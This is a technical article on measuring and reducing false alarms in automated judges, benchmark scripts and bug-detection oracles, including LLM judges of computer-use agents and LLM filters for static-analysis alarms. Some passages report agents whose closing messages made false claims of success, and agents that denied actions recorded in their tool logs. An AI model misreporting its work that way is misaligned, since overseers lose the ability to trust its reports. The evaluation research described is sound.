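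3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. It ignores the agent's closing message, which often contained false claims.

Six agents attempted the tasks, and at least two people labelled each run. WebJudge agreed with the human labels in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. An older judge that saw only the last screenshot agreed in about 79% of cases, and less often on longer runs.

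These figures don't reveal how many of the errors were false alarms, but the paper also gives the success rates according to people and to the judge, which is enough to work it out. Let *h* be the share of runs that people labelled successful, *j* the share that the judge accepted, and *d* the share on which they disagreed. Then:

- False alarm rate = (*d* + *h* − *j*) ÷ 2*h*
- Missed-fault rate = (*d* − *h* + *j*) ÷ 2(1 − *h*)

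For OpenAI's agent Operator, people counted 61.3% successes and WebJudge with o4-mini counted 58.3%, and they disagreed on 16.3% of runs. The false alarm rate was therefore 15.7% and the missed-fault rate 17.2%. Pooling all six agents gives these results:

| WebJudge's model | Agreement | False alarm rate | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 11% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 85.7% | 23% | 9% |

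The judge with slightly better agreement raised twice as many false alarms. Someone who wants to avoid overstating an agent's ability might prefer it, but a developer who has to investigate every reported failure might not.

### Requirements that nobody stated

A judge that has every screen can still apply the wrong standard. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which first writes a scoring sheet for each task. Early versions of these sheets contained "phantom criteria", which are requirements the task did not state. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The sheet also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 points and failed. With those three requirements removed, it scored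 5 out of 6 and passed.

Scoring sheets can also penalize one mistake twice. If one criterion is to identify the right neighbourhood and the next is to search for hotels there, an agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses points for both. The revised verifier scores each step based on the information the agent had at the time. It also writes the sheet before it is given the run, because a model that did both at once tended to adapt the criteria to what the agent had done.

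Another kind of false alarm occurred in booking tasks that required the agent to stop before the final purchase. The verifier failed agents that stopped in the right place with the right selections if their message did not repeat the details. A new rule required the verifier to treat a brief message as a minor flaw when the screenshots confirm the selections.

Rosset and colleagues compared the finished verifier with WebJudge and the judge from WebVoyager, an older benchmark, on two sets of runs. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The first set had 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, and the second had 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web labelled by outside annotators. Each table cell gives the false alarm rate followed by the missed-fault rate.

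| Judge | Model | 140 runs | 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 24% / 45% | 12% / 60% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 44% / 10% | 18% / 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% / 22% | 12% / 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% / 7% | 29% / 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% / 1% | 31% / 8% |

The abstract emphasizes a near-zero "false positive" rate, which here means that the verifier missed almost no faults, but it still rejected about a third of the successful runs. The older judges became stricter in all four comparisons when given a newer model, so an upgrade can cause more false alarms even when overall accuracy improves.

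The verifier's false alarm rate on the 106 runs also depends on when the annotators labelled them. They first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, and the rate was 62%. After they saw the verdict and its reasons, they changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, and the rate fell to 35%. (The 31% in the table comes from a separate calculation with the later labels.) The published figures imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 30 to about 17.

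Some of these changes were clearly right. One agent, asked to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, set the filters correctly but chose a car that was not the cheapest in the results. An annotator noticed this only after reading the verifier's explanation. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and a second review without the verdict would have helped separate real corrections from deference.

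*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a similar problem in an audit of programs that detect particular behaviours in agents' runs. The reviewers could see the automatic labels, and in 67 of 90 runs they confirmed all the labels for a run in one step. The paper warns that this favours agreement.

### Scripts that accept only one answer

A final-state check can read the environment perfectly and still reject a valid result. When Cui and colleagues reviewed Claude's runs on OSWorld-Verified, they found 34 successes that the benchmark's scripts had rejected, about 14% of all successful runs. They found no failed run that the scripts had accepted. Three examples show different reasons for the rejections:

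- **Route.** The task was to change Chrome's language to Korean. The agent did so with a shell command, but the script accepted only a change made through the interface.
- **Wording.** The agent had to identify the mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
- **Position.** The agent had to add a column to a table with columns A and B. It used column D, and the script checked only C. The task didn't specify a position, although many users would expect C.

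The count of 34 is conservative because two annotators had to agree before the researchers overruled a script.

Gan and colleagues found a similar problem on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of shopping, forum, coding and map websites. GPT-5.5 attempted the tasks under four conditions. People reviewed every run that the automatic evaluator had rejected and found 9 to 14 successes per condition. If every run the evaluator accepted was a real success, which the reviewers didn't check, its false alarm rate was 15.5% to 24.6%. Many of the rejected runs had the right answer in the wrong format. In others, the agent had made the right change but the evaluator didn't detect it, or the agent had finished the task but ended the run with an incompatible command.

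These errors also distorted a comparison of step limits. With one version of the agent, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to reduce the number of completed tasks from 49 to 43. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the evaluator's errors.

Older figures suggest an even higher rate. Experts judged 38% of the WebArena runs in *AgentRewardBench* successful, while the scripts accepted 26%, according to the figures that Xue and colleagues reproduce. Of the accepted runs, 79% were real successes, so the scripts rejected about 46% of the successful runs.

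That estimate assumes the experts' labels are correct. Rosset and colleagues had another expert re-examine 30 runs from across *AgentRewardBench* that the original experts had labelled successful, and the new expert judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to choose an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose an item with a mobile screenshot. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct reports of failure.

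### Auditing reported failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 reported failures from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed each run, and people reviewed every run the models disagreed on and a sample of the others.

| Benchmark | Reported failures | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
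| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. Dong and colleagues didn't audit any passes, so the study can't show how often the benchmarks missed faults.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. In one broken task, the agent had to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. No agent could complete that task, so a more tolerant script would not help. In other broken tasks, websites blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

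In a sample of 24, no verdict from WorkArena proved wrong, although one remained unclear. Its scripts check specific records and fields in business software, so final-state checks don't have to be over-strict, at least where a task has one well-defined result. The sample is too small to rule out such errors there.

The audit also found fewer mistakes without screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, one model found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Publishing only actions and text therefore makes a benchmark's mistakes harder for others to find.

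Several groups have tried to repair WebArena. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three agents had all failed, and found annotation errors in 75 and evaluation problems in 59. These were the most suspicious tasks, so these proportions don't apply to the whole benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks, fixing problems that ranged from spelling mistakes to wrong reference answers.

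*WebArena Verified* describes a more complete repair. The researchers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced simple text matching with comparisons that allow for different formats. For tasks that change something, their scripts check the stored data. For the one agent they tested, false negatives fell by about 11%.

The repaired benchmark also requires agents to answer in a fixed structure. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation lists separate fields for the operation, its status and any retrieved data, so the script doesn't have to extract an answer from a sentence. An agent can still fail solely because it ignores the format, but according to the documentation, modern models rarely have trouble with it.

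A repair can also make a check too lenient. Accepting any file name that contains "Hua" would fix the mountain example, but it would also accept a wrong mountain whose name contains those letters. Dong and colleagues recommend testing each script on both valid alternatives and wrong results.

### False findings of misconduct

Some transcript judges look for misconduct such as deception. A false statement alone doesn't establish deception, because the agent may have been mistaken. For example, if a website displays a booking number but fails to save the booking, an agent that reports success has repeated the website's error.

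*DecepEval* (2026) has its judge check five conditions. The truth must be verifiable, the agent must have received it, the agent's answer must conflict with it on an important point, and the conflict must be able to mislead the recipient. Finally, the judge must rule out ordinary errors, tool failures and honest disclosure. *Trilemma* (2026) likewise counts a claim as false only if something the agent had already read contradicts it. Its judge receives every tool call and result in order, so it can check what the agent had read before making the claim.

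A judge that must quote the agent can still report false findings, because a quotation proves only that the agent wrote something, not that it was false. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a judge compared an agent's statements with reference documents and gave a quotation and a reason for each false claim it reported. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of these reports were wrong, and the researchers applied corrections to the whole dataset.

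Agents' admissions were also unreliable. In 2,768 transcripts from the same study, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the judge had reported none. The researchers had the listed statements checked again and found that only 795 of these transcripts contained an admission that named a verifiable falsehood. They reclassified the other 1,973, or 71%.

Code can catch quotations that a judge invents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) counts a lie only if the judge's quotation matches something the agent wrote. The judge also marked pressure or urgency, but the study excluded that label from its verdicts after the judge disagreed with human labels in about a third of cases. The judge could find the right passage and still disagree with people about whether it amounted to pressure.

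Judges also reported false failures when they did not apply the rules the agent had to follow. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents that handled bank customers' requests. When a transfer matched an entry in a screening check, the bank's manual required the agent to tell the customer that the transfer was "under standard processing". The judges often labelled this wording misleading. It might well mislead a customer, but the manual required it, and the study excluded those labels.

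Tool logs in the same study also revealed that agents sometimes denied actions they had carried out. Both judges agreed that this happened in 26.1% of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule. A reviewer who read only the agent's message would have recorded a correct refusal. If the task had been to carry out that action, the same message could have caused a false alarm by leading the reviewer to conclude that the agent had not done it.

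There is still little evidence on how often such judges are wrong. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a human expert disagreed with 1 of 16 judgements from a single long interaction. The agent had proposed a threshold that was not in its source file, which the judge labelled falsification and the expert considered a neutral suggestion. High agreement can also be misleading when the behaviour is rare. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, one detector looked for agents that verified their work, and 75 of 81 human labels were negative. A detector that labelled every case negative would have agreed with 93% of the human labels. The real detector's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.29.

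## Measuring false alarms and deciding which ones to report

An oracle can judge most runs correctly and still be wrong about most of the failures it reports. This happens when real failures are rare, because false alarms on a small share of correct runs can outnumber them.

### Why rare faults lower precision

Suppose a team runs a program 1,000 times and it behaves wrongly in 50 of those runs. The oracle catches 80% of the faulty runs and has a false alarm rate of 10%, so it reports 40 of the 50 faulty runs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of its 135 reports are real, a precision of 29.6%. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it would raise only 19 false alarms, and its precision would be 67.8%. Catching every faulty run while keeping the 10% false alarm rate would raise precision only to 34.5%.

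Let *p* be the share of runs that are faulty, *c* the share of faults the oracle catches (its catch rate) and *f* its false alarm rate. Then:

- Precision = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps the catch rate at 80% and varies the other two.

| Faulty runs per 1,000 | Precision, 10% false alarm rate | Precision, 2% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| 150 | 58.5% | 87.6% |
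| 50 | 29.6% | 67.8% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 28.8% |

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of correct and faulty cases, as in the first row. An oracle with 89% precision on such a benchmark would have 7.5% precision in a project where 1% of runs are faulty, even with the same error rates. A published precision, such as the 46% of *RippleGUItester*, therefore applies only to projects with a similar share of faults.

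### Recovering the true fault rate

Teams also use oracles to estimate how often a program fails, and false alarms distort that estimate too. In the example, the oracle raises an alarm in 13.5% of runs, but only 5% are faulty. The alarm rate *a* equals *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* gives the true fault rate:

- *p* = (*a* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. With the 2% false alarm rate, the alarm rate is 5.9%, and it again gives 0.039 ÷ 0.78 = 0.05, or 5%.

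*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests, to LLM judges. The formula looks different in the 2025 paper because "positive" there means that the judge accepts an answer as correct, but the result is the same.

The correction needs a judge that flags faulty cases clearly more often than correct ones. In Cuadron and Gupta's results, GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong and correct implementations almost equally often, which would make the denominator 0.012. A tiny error in any measured rate would then make the estimate meaningless.

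When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, even with a good judge. If the team in the example measured a false alarm rate of 12% instead of 10%, it would estimate a fault rate of 2.2%. If it measured 8%, it would estimate 7.6%. Measuring the catch rate incorrectly as 70% would only change the estimate to 5.8%. Such a team should therefore spend most of its labelling effort on correct runs.

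Lee and colleagues also give a variance formula that a team can use to work out how many cases to label. With 200 labelled correct cases and 50 labelled faulty ones, the estimated fault rate for the 1,000 runs is 5% plus or minus about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. With 2,000 correct cases, 50 faulty ones and 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, for instance ten cases of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how many more of each to label.

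Simple confidence intervals are least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare faults. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore calculates its intervals on a log-odds scale and converts them back, which also keeps them between 0 and 1.

The labelled sample can contain a larger share of faults than the real runs without biasing the correction, as long as the catch rate and false alarm rate are the same in both. Mahmud found artificial bugs easier to detect than real ones, so a team that measures the catch rate on artificial bugs will underestimate how many faults its program has.

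### Building the labelled sample

A team can measure these two rates only on cases whose correct verdict it knows. The sample needs both correct and faulty cases. Checking only the alarms gives the oracle's precision but doesn't reveal missed faults, so the team also has to check some of the runs the oracle passed. If faults are too rare to find enough this way, the team has to add known ones.

Decisions that people made for other reasons are poor labels of false alarms. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a tool that looks for passwords and access keys left in source code. A developer may dismiss one of its alerts because it was false, or because they have already replaced the key, accept the risk or need to clear the alert to continue working. GitHub therefore recommends manual review for important or ambiguous groups of cases.

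At the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers examine every alarm from static analysis of the company's source code, and a second reviewer checks each alarm they dismiss. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these decisions as labels in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. Reviewers should ideally decide before they see the oracle's verdict, because the annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study changed many labels after seeing it.

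Each fault should count once. Suppose an oracle produces 20 reports, of which 12 are real and 8 are false, so its precision is 60%. If 10 of the real reports describe the same crash, the oracle has found 3 faults. If the 8 false alarms are all different, 3 of the 11 distinct findings are real, or 27%. Repeated reports also make the sample seem larger than it is, so any confidence interval calculated from them will be too narrow.

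The sample should be as messy as the real cases. In one of GitHub's examples, a model has to assess one value but might instead discuss a nearby value whose name looks more like a secret key's. A test set with only one candidate value per example would never reveal this mistake.

Excluding difficult cases also changes the base rate of false alarms. Du and colleagues removed duplicates, unresolved cases, alarms on outdated code and alarms with missing context. Of the 433 alarms that remained, 76% were false. Before these exclusions, more than 90% were false.

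A false alarm rate measured on a small sample needs a confidence interval. If an oracle raises no alarms on 30 correct cases, its false alarm rate could still be almost 10%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

### When the test cases themselves are defective

Researchers often create faulty cases on purpose, and this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gives an example from a comparison of LLM judges in Turkish and English. Each item paired a correct answer with a false one written by a language model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. One judge, GLM, did so for 96% of the English items but only 64% of the Turkish ones.

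The 64% came from a test with 500 Turkish items. An earlier test with 50 items had shown the same pattern, with a 54% success rate. When a different model wrote the false answers, GLM got every item right, which seemed to confirm that GLM had trouble with the first model's writing.

The real cause was an output limit of five tokens (short pieces of text). Ballı had set it for the judges, which only had to answer "A" or "B", but it also applied by mistake to the model that wrote the false answers. In the affected set, 81% of the false answers began with a phrase such as "of course" and then broke off, 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM chose correctly in all 80 items of a new test.

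A larger sample could not reveal the problem, because the new items had the same defect. Ballı found it by reading about twenty of them, and recommends reading 15–20 from each source before calculating statistics. If 30% of the items are defective, a sample of 13 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If only 5% are defective, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance, so this check can easily miss rarer defects.

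When a script creates the faulty version from a correct one, a program can partly check that the fault was introduced. Ballı had a script change one number in 30 of 50 sentences and skip the other 20. Comparing the sentences before and after found all 20 that were skipped. The same comparison works for programs with planted bugs, but it isn't enough, because two programs with different code can behave identically. A team should also run both versions on an input that is supposed to expose the bug. Otherwise, an oracle that rightly passes a harmless change will appear to have missed a fault.

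### Meta's catching tests

A deployment at Meta shows these problems in a large company. Most test generation tools produce what Harman and colleagues call hardening tests, which pass on the current code and guard against later regressions. A catching test is meant to fail on a newly proposed code change, so that the engineer can correct the change before it goes live. Execution-based filtering, which removes tests that fail, would discard catching tests.

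A just-in-time test only has to be ready before the first person reviews the change. Harman and colleagues put that wait at about eight hours in a typical company, which gives a tool time to run tests repeatedly and sort out false alarms.

The more elaborate of the two methods that Becker and colleagues deployed works as follows:

1. A risk model selects the previous day's code changes that are most likely to cause serious failures. This raises the share of faulty changes, and with it the precision.
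2. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and lists ways in which it could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the model writes a copy of the old version that contains such a fault.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the faulty copy.
5. The tool runs these tests on the actual new version and keeps the ones that fail.

The simpler method skips steps 2 and 3. It treats the change itself as the fault and looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

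The table compares both methods with tests generated for other purposes. Its third row combines three variants.

| Method | Tests generated | Passed on the old version, failed on the new | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the purpose and risks of the change | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
| Treat the change as the fault | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Write hardening tests for the old version | 6,693 | 109 | 1.6% |
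| Reuse discarded hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **22,126** | **231** | **1.0%** |

These 231 tests detected a change in behaviour, but most changes in behaviour are intentional. To find patterns that indicate a false alarm, engineers examined 600 such failures by hand. The main patterns fall into three groups:

- **Broken runs.** The program that runs the tests crashed, or a web server was down.
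- **Badly built tests.** The test used invalid data, or its mocks (simple stand-ins for other parts of the system) behaved incorrectly.
- **Tests tied to details of the code.** The test required a method to stay private, for example, or to be called a certain number of times.

Other rules flag signs of a real fault, such as a value that switches from true to false even though the code change didn't touch the expression that defines it, or any difference in behaviour after a change that should only reorganise the code.

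Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each assess the same failures using the test, the record of its run, the code change and the inferred purpose. Each model rates the likelihood of a real fault as low, medium or high, and the tool takes the middle rating. Another score uses the probability that Llama assigns to answering yes or no.

The LLM assessors reduced the number of failures people had to review by about 70%. Their precision in identifying false alarms was over 98%, but Becker and colleagues warn against giving this figure much weight. Almost all of the failures were false alarms, so an assessor that dismissed every one would also have had very high precision. Becker and colleagues believe from experience that discarding the lowest-scoring failures lost no real faults, but they report no measured rate of missed faults.

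There is some statistical evidence that the assessors can recognise real faults. Becker and colleagues compared the scores for code changes that reviewers had accepted with the scores for changes that had been rejected, abandoned or sent back. The scores differed significantly in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for the simpler method, but in only one of six for the method that infers the purpose of a change. The assessors also agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Becker and colleagues think the assessors may pick up different signals, but some of the disagreement could be noise.

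After this filtering, the team took 41 failures to engineers, and eight proved real. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures in production, two led to additional safeguards in the code, and two were in code changes that their developers abandoned. Precision was therefore 19.5%, with a 95% interval of about 10–34%. The paper gives the number of faults as seven in one passage, apparently from an earlier count, but only eight matches the stated percentage.

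In this deployment, 33 of the 41 messages to engineers did not lead to a confirmed bug, although Meta claims in its public summary that the tests require human review only when they have caught a bug.

### When an alarm is worth reporting

Whether 19.5% is good enough depends on how much a false alarm costs and how much a catch is worth. Let *r* be the probability that a particular alarm is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *B* the net benefit of a catch after subtracting the work of handling the report. Reporting the alarm is worthwhile on average if *rB* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, which is the same as:

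- *r* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose catching a real fault saves a net 120 minutes. The table applies the rule to the oracle from the start of this section, which reported 40 real faults and 95 false alarms.

| What the engineer receives | Cost of a false alarm | Reporting threshold | Total benefit of the 135 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about changed behaviour | 5 minutes | 4% | 4,325 minutes saved |
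| A failing test to debug | 60 minutes | 33.3% | 900 minutes lost |

The oracle's precision of 29.6% is well above the first threshold but just below the second, so its reports are useful when sent as short questions but harmful when assigned as debugging tasks. Meta's 19.5% would also lie between the two thresholds.

Meta sends engineers a short chat message that describes how the behaviour changed and asks whether they expected it. For the leap-year function, the message could be "`isLeapYear(1900)` used to return `false` and now returns `true`. Is that expected?" Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change, and they had to look at the test only if the change surprised them. The question also lets someone who knows the purpose of the change decide what was expected, and no record of the run can show that purpose.

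Some messages take much longer to check than others. Becker and colleagues compare a message about a value that switched from true to false with one about a few items that changed order in a large data structure. They estimate that a tool could acceptably report ten times as many false alarms per real fault for the first kind of message. The acceptable number of false alarms per real fault is *B* ÷ *C*, so the formula gives the same result if the second kind takes ten times as long to dismiss.

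The rule applies to each alarm separately. A set of alarms with an overall precision of 20% may include some that are almost certainly real and many that aren't worth reporting. A model's confidence score can help separate them, but only if a labelled sample shows that the scores are accurate, for example that about 20% of the alarms scored at 20% are real.

False alarms can also become more harmful over time. Besides the minutes each one takes, an engineer who has dismissed many of them may start to ignore real alarms.

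Sometimes a missed fault could do so much harm that nobody can estimate *B* reliably. GitHub faced this problem because hiding an alert about a real access key can be much worse than showing an unnecessary alert. It limited how far the share of real keys caught could fall, then chose the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit.

### Whether several judges are better than one

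Another way to reduce false alarms is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, because exactly two judges are wrong in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three are wrong in 0.1% (0.1³). But if all three rely on the same misleading record, such as a screenshot taken before the page had loaded, they are wrong in the same cases, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

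For the 1,000 runs, a majority vote of three independent judges would catch 89.6% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 2.8%, which gives a precision of 62.7%. If the judges all made the same errors, precision would stay at 29.6%, the same as for a single judge.

In practice, judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. To express how much the judges overlap, Kohli calculated the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

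- *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here, *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, *ρ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99%. The majority vote did about as well as the best single judge on this dataset and worse on two others. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the human annotators also disagreed about many of these sentences.

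The problem also occurs with newer, more accurate models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On one dataset, each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the majority was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On a harder dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, less than the average judge's 71%.

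The errors of models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of several Gemini models. Adding five weaker models reduced the correlation, but on the first dataset the larger panel was less accurate than the three strong models alone. Both studies mainly concern text, so the numbers may differ for test oracles.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a program analyser, some of which were invented. When a note falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely claimed that a check was missing, the models usually looked for the check and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

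Three judges given the same false reassurance are therefore likely to miss the same fault. A false warning was less harmful in this experiment, but the models could check it against the code. A judge with only a screenshot taken too early has nothing to check it against.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. It worked better to check each note in a separate model call and then show the judge which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy under false reassurances by 12 percentage points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

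For the same reason, a second screenshot taken a few seconds later may be more useful than a second opinion on the first one. The labelled sample can show whether another judge is worth adding. If two judges are each wrong on 20 of 200 cases and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about two of the same cases. If both are wrong on 12 of the same cases, agreement between them adds little.

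### Filtering static-analysis alarms

Static analysers were producing false alarms long before LLM oracles were, and several teams now use language models to decide which of the analysers' alarms to show. This filtering can make a noisy analyser precise, but any real bug the model dismisses goes unreported.

Du and colleagues tested such filters on the 433 alarms from Tencent, 328 false and 105 real. The alarms concerned null pointers (references to nothing), out-of-bounds array access, and division by zero. The ranges cover four models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

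| Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt with examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA, which adds the surrounding code | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA, which also checks whether the program can reach the error | 94–98% | 75–88% |

LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the suspicious line. The model then checks whether those conditions can hold. Some of the researchers had developed LLM4PFA, so an independent comparison would be useful.

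A filter took 2–110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents per alarm, while a person needed 10–20 minutes. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of a filter's quality. LineVul, an older neural model, reached 76% accuracy by dismissing every alarm, including all 105 real bugs.

The reporting rule helps choose between versions of LLM4PFA, the best filter. With GPT-4o, it kept about 79 real bugs and 7 false alarms. With Claude Opus 4, it kept about 92 real bugs and 20 false alarms. Using Claude Opus 4 therefore adds about 13 real bugs and 13 false alarms, so the extra reports are worth showing unless a false alarm does more harm than catching a real bug does good.

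The rule also applies to dismissing alarms. About 4% of the alarms that the Claude version dismissed were real bugs. If reviewing a false alarm takes ten minutes, dismissing this group is worthwhile only if catching a bug is worth less than four hours on average. The share of real bugs among dismissed alarms would be lower in Tencent's full stream, where fewer than 10% of alarms are real. But the filter's precision would also fall, from 83% to about 62% or less, even if it handled the excluded cases as well as the others.

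Results on operating-system code were less favourable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* compared Evident, which leaves the final decision to a program analyser, with filters that leave it to the model. All used GPT-5.5 on the same 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs from Android drivers.

| Filter | False alarms removed | Confirmed bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 |
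| Codex, told to avoid dismissing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, a specialised LLM filter | 127 | 14 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 |

The model-based filters had higher overall accuracy than Evident because false alarms were four times as common as bugs. The warning to Codex was still worth adding because it kept Codex from dismissing seven bugs and left only one more false alarm in place.

Dismissing an alarm is harder than confirming one, because a single run that triggers the error confirms a bug, but a safe dismissal requires that no possible run can trigger it. In one case, an earlier LLM filter and human reviewers both overlooked a real bug. The alarm looked false because the code checked that a number was at most 16 before using it as a limit. But the number was a 64-bit integer that the program shortened to 32 bits after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative,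 then becomes 17 when shortened.

The risk of dismissing a real bug also depends on the type of bug. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed 1,411 real vulnerabilities from a public benchmark and wrongly dismissed 314 (22%). It dismissed less than 3% in several categories where untrusted input reaches a command or database query, because it could follow the input through the code. It did much worse on weaknesses without such a visible path. It sometimes dismissed these as matters of good practice or assumed protections that didn't exist. A team could let the filter automatically dismiss alarms in the first group and have a person review the rest.
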